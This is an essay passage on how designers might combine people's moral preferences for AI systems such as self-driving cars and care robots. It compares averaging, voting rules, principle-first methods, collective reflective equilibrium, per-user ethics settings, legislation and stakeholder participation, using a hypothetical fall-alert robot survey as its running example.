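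Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or ill-informed answers to cancel out when the answers are averaged. That works for errors that point in different directions, but it wouldn't remove a prejudice that most people share. Baum adds that anyone who says crowds reach better moral conclusions needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd.

Averaging also gives minorities less than a proportional say. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, modelled a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. If the minority is 25% of the population and the groups agree on half of all cases, the minority gets its way in about 20% of the disputed ones. If they agree on only one case in six, that falls to about 9%. Under a simple majority vote, the minority would lose every dispute. It also loses every dispute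 under averaging if both groups can exaggerate their preferences to pull the average their way and the outcome is stable.

Other voting rules give each group its share of wins over a series of decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests such rules on Moral Machine data, using models of countries' preferences as the voters, but cautions that the results don't show that such models are fit for use. Taking turns is a sensible way to decide which flatmate's room a robot cleans first, but it would be much harder to defend to the family of someone who died as a result.

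### Three choices behind every vote

Baum argues that society has no single ethical view for a machine to discover. Before a machine can follow "society's values", its designers must choose whose views count (standing), how to find out what those people think (measurement) and how to combine their views (aggregation). They can't leave these choices to the machine, because the choices must be made before it can consult anyone. Similarly, women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

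A hypothetical survey on fall alerts shows how much depends on these choices. A care provider asks 100 people to rank three robot designs it is considering. With user control, the robot calls for help only if the person asks. With a delay, it calls if the person is still on the floor after ten minutes. With an immediate alert, it calls as soon as the person falls.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
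|---|---|---|---|
| 40 older people | User control | Delay | Immediate alert |
| 35 relatives | Immediate alert | Delay | User control |
| 25 paid carers | Delay | Immediate alert | User control |

Any of the three designs can win, depending on how the provider counts the same preferences. If it counts first choices, user control wins with 40 votes. If it compares the designs two at a time, delay wins, because 60 people prefer it to user control and 65 prefer it to an immediate alert. If it holds a run-off between the two designs with the most first choices, delay drops out and the carers switch to the immediate alert, which beats user control by 60 to 40.

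Even pairwise votes sometimes produce no overall winner, a result known as Condorcet's paradox. If the relatives ranked delay last instead of second, user control would beat delay by 75 to 25, delay would beat the immediate alert by 65 to 35, and the immediate alert would beat user control by 60 to 40.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the common voting rules all select the same winner when a population is modeled as one set of average scores with random variation around them. The proof does not cover the 100 people in this survey, because they form three groups with different priorities.

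Whose views are counted, known as standing, matters as much as how they are counted. If the provider surveys only relatives and carers, perhaps because some of the older people have dementia and are harder to interview, the immediate alert wins by 35 to 25. User control wins unanimously if only the older people are surveyed. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could deliberately influence the values such a system combines. For example, a company that sells a call-centre subscription with the robot would have an obvious reason to survey relatives.

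Baum illustrates the measurement of people's values with an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copies her driving will speed, while a car that follows her view of how she should drive will save energy. Similarly, an older person might rank user control first in a survey but never switch off the alarm at home. She may have come to value the alarm, or may not have found the switch. Asking how strongly people feel would add information, but someone who considers control over her own home non-negotiable can't easily give it a score out of ten.

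Supporters of voting can reply that everyone else faces these choices too. An ethicist who writes the rule alone, for example, has given only one person a say. The provider could also publish its choices and check whether different ones would change the result. Delay does fairly well on this test, since it is nobody's last choice and wins if a first choice earns two points and a second choice one (125 points, against 95 for the immediate alert and 80 for user control). However, all these counts give a relative's vote the same weight as that of the person on the floor, and no counting method can show whether that is fair.

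### Screening preferences first

Suppose most residents of a care home want its robot to serve people of their own ethnic group first. Under value sensitive design, the design team would study the residents' values, but Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that the method has no standard for telling good stakeholder values from bad ones. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren took up this criticism again in 2018. The team should reject the residents' preference, but its reason has to come from outside value sensitive design.

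*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) similarly argues that when machines learn values by observing people, facts about people's behaviour can't justify the claim that machines ought to share our values, whatever they are, because that is itself a moral claim. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, repeated their racist and misogynistic remarks, and was soon taken offline. Learning only from unbiased people doesn't solve the problem, because choosing those people already requires a standard.

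Kim and colleagues therefore want moral principles to come first. A principle determines what would have to be true for an action to be acceptable, and data show whether it is true. For example, a principle might forbid a robot to tell relatives about a fall without the resident's consent. Interviews could then establish whether residents had consented and understood what they were agreeing to, but the majority's wishes would not be treated as a principle. Kim and colleagues don't try to defend the principles they use, so a developer who adopts their method still has to decide whose principles to start from.

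Savulescu and colleagues start from both preferences and principles. They build on reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls outlined in 1951. A person compares their considered judgments about particular cases with their general principles, and revises one or the other until they fit. Someone might think the robot should call for help if Louis has been on the floor for hours, and also that a competent adult may refuse help. If Louis told the robot last week never to call, these two beliefs conflict. The person could give up the judgment, or narrow the principle to cover only refusals the adult can confirm at the time. They would then test the narrower principle on other cases, such as an unconscious patient who refused resuscitation in writing, and revise it again if it gives the wrong answer.

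In the collective version, the judgments about cases come from the public. Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and lay people compare them with several ethical theories, without relying on their own intuitions or trying to settle which theory is correct. Savulescu and colleagues apply the procedure to several Moral Machine preferences, including the preference for sparing the young:

1. They check whether the data represent the population. Most visitors were young men, but thousands of other people also took part, and no demographic trait reversed any of the preferences. Savulescu and colleagues consider this good enough.
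2. They check whether the presentation produced the answers. Written and illustrated versions of the dilemmas gave the same results.
3. They compare what people say with what they do. Age already affects who gets an organ transplant in some contexts, which suggests that the preference is genuine.
4. They test the preference against ethical theories. A utilitarian would favour the young, who have more well-being ahead of them. A Kantian, who believes that everyone has equal dignity, would reject the preference, as the German ethics commission did. A contractualist asks what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash, and would plausibly favour the young. But in a study of whom to save in intensive care, people tended to prefer a coin toss when one infant would live to 40 and the other to 41.
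5. The deliberators recommend a policy, ideally after a citizens' jury has discussed the question, and the democratic process takes over. On age, Savulescu and colleagues want more deliberation. They suggest that it might be right to save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but to toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

Other preferences are easier to deal with. All three theories reject sparing women before men, so that preference is excluded however popular it is. Two of the theories and most of the public support saving more lives, so that preference is kept.

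The preference for the young arguably should have been rejected at the second step. When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, about 80% did, so the preference depends at least partly on how the question is asked.

The fourth step has a deeper problem, because counting theories is another kind of vote and the result depends on which theories are counted. If a second theory based on equal dignity replaced contractualism, the preference for the young would be rejected two to one. Savulescu and colleagues favour theories that have survived decades of criticism in moral philosophy, which gives much of the power back to ethicists. They admit they have no recipe for cases where theories conflict over a popular preference. The later *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* says that when theory and intuition diverge, it is "not exactly clear how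 we decide which to modify".

The deliberators could also mistake their own prejudices for facts. Savulescu and colleagues say that whether a utilitarian would save non-disabled people first depends on how disability affects well-being. They cite psychological research in which people without disabilities, including doctors, tended to misjudge what living with one would be like. A panel without disabled members could easily make the same mistake.

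Even so, the procedure has an advantage over a survey total because it requires a reason for accepting or rejecting a popular preference and reliably excludes preferences that no serious theory supports, such as those based on race.

### Letting each user choose

Another option is to have no common rule and let each passenger choose. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a car with a knob that its passenger can set before a trip. The car sacrifices its passengers to save others in altruistic mode, minimises deaths in impartial mode, and protects its passengers in egoistic mode. The paper's argument is mainly legal. The law may excuse a driver who kills someone to save their own life, on the grounds of necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger and may have no such excuse. The knob gives the passenger, whose own life is at stake,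 both the choice and the responsibility for it.

Real crashes are uncertain, so a finer version of the knob gives the passenger's life a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and a pedestrian's life the weight 1 − *x*. If swerving endangers only the passenger and staying on course endangers only the pedestrian, the car swerves when

$$x \cdot P(\text{passenger dies}) < (1-x) \cdot P(\text{pedestrian dies})$$

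Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The car multiplies the passenger's risk by 0.6 and the pedestrian's by 0.4, which gives 0.30 and 0.36, so it swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the second figure would be 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although an impartial car would swerve. At *x* = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues think the law would have to limit such selfishness, and that people who choose selfish settings should pay more for insurance.

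In 2016, Gogoll and Müller argued that the state should instead require every car to minimise harm to everyone affected. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, summarises their reasoning, which treats the choice of settings as a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off when all do so. In an invented example, each person's yearly risk of dying is 4 in a million if everyone chooses the impartial setting. Someone who alone switches to the selfish setting lowers their own risk to 3. If everyone switches, the risk rises to 6, and anyone who switches back alone raises their own to 7. Nobody then has a selfish reason to switch back, so returning the risk to 4 takes a rule that binds everyone.

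This argument assumes that most people would choose selfishly. People do say they would rather buy a car that protects them. But in a representative German survey by Krügel about risks in ordinary traffic, respondents were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. If people behaved that way on real roads, the dilemma would be less severe, though a minority with very selfish settings could still endanger everyone else.

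Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings and would give cars no rule for choosing between lives. He argues that a mandatory setting takes a moral decision away from the individual, and that either kind can use some people merely as a means of saving others. Having no rule avoids an official ranking of lives, but a car's software must still determine how much room to leave a cyclist. Krügel argues that such manoeuvres distribute risk whether or not anyone programs them to, and that "hitting the brakes" doesn't avoid the problem.

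The case for user choice is much stronger when the user bears most of the risk. As Baum points out, a car that learns its driving values only from its occupants denies everyone else a say. Louis's alarm is different because he is the one who will be on the floor if he falls. His daughters-in-law bear some of the burden, which gives them a reason to negotiate with him about how much help they will provide, but not obviously a right to set his alarm.

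### Elected governments

Passengers can't reasonably decide how much risk pedestrians face, so self-driving cars need some rules that bind people who disagree with them. Elected governments have a good claim to make these rules, because voters can remove them and a later parliament can change the law. Savulescu and colleagues also leave the final decision to the democratic process. They think even an unpopular law can be legitimate if the public helped make it, for example by electing the people who passed it.

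A fair procedure can produce an unjust rule. Bracanović compares crash settings for self-driving cars with abortion, euthanasia and capital punishment, where winning a referendum doesn't make a practice right. Elections also exclude children under 15, who make up about a quarter of the world's population and will live with self-driving cars for longer than today's voters.

Defenders of political procedures can accept all this, because having the authority to make a rule is different from being right about it. A court's judgment binds both sides even if the judge made a mistake, which is one reason to allow appeals. People can obey a traffic law while campaigning against it. Constitutional rights can also stop a majority from adopting some rules, such as one that favours an ethnic group. Parents can speak for their children's interests, though they don't always do so well.

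Legislatures, however, are poorly suited to settling details such as whether Louis's robot should wait five minutes or fifteen. A parliament could require providers to offer a delay, set a maximum if longer waits turn out to cause serious injuries, and let Louis choose within that limit.

### Participation without power

Laws will leave many decisions to companies, which may consult the people affected. Mona Sloane and colleagues warn that participation can give a project legitimacy without giving participants any power, a practice they call "participation-washing". Suppose the care provider surveys its 100 people, then installs the immediate alert because it had already signed a contract with a call centre. It could truthfully advertise that it had consulted older people, relatives and carers, even though their answers didn't affect the decision.

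One way to check whether a consultation was more than a formality is to ask whether different answers from participants would have led to a different machine. That was possible only if the provider consulted them before it signed the contract. The provider should also say at the start which decisions are still open, including whether to use the robot at all, and later publish what participants wanted, what it changed and why it refused the rest.

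Publication makes a decision easier to criticise but leaves it with the provider. To share power, the provider would have to let participants block some decisions. Residents could have a veto over who receives data about their falls, or elect members to the committee that approves changes to the alarm. They would need to be paid for their time and to get technical advice from someone who doesn't work for the provider, which could otherwise steer them by controlling what they know. They should also keep these powers after the robot arrives, since that is when they will learn what it is like to live with.

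The provider could object that if residents vote to switch off the alarms and somebody dies, the family will sue the provider, not the residents. This is a good reason to let the provider insist on a minimum level of safety, but not to let it decide which relatives receive the data.

A residents' committee can also neglect minorities. Five residents who want the robot to ask before it enters their rooms could lose every vote to twenty who don't mind. Feffer and colleagues recommend deliberation that gives disadvantaged groups an effective voice, instead of relying on a formula to combine everyone's preferences. An easier solution in this case is to have the robot follow a different rule at each door.
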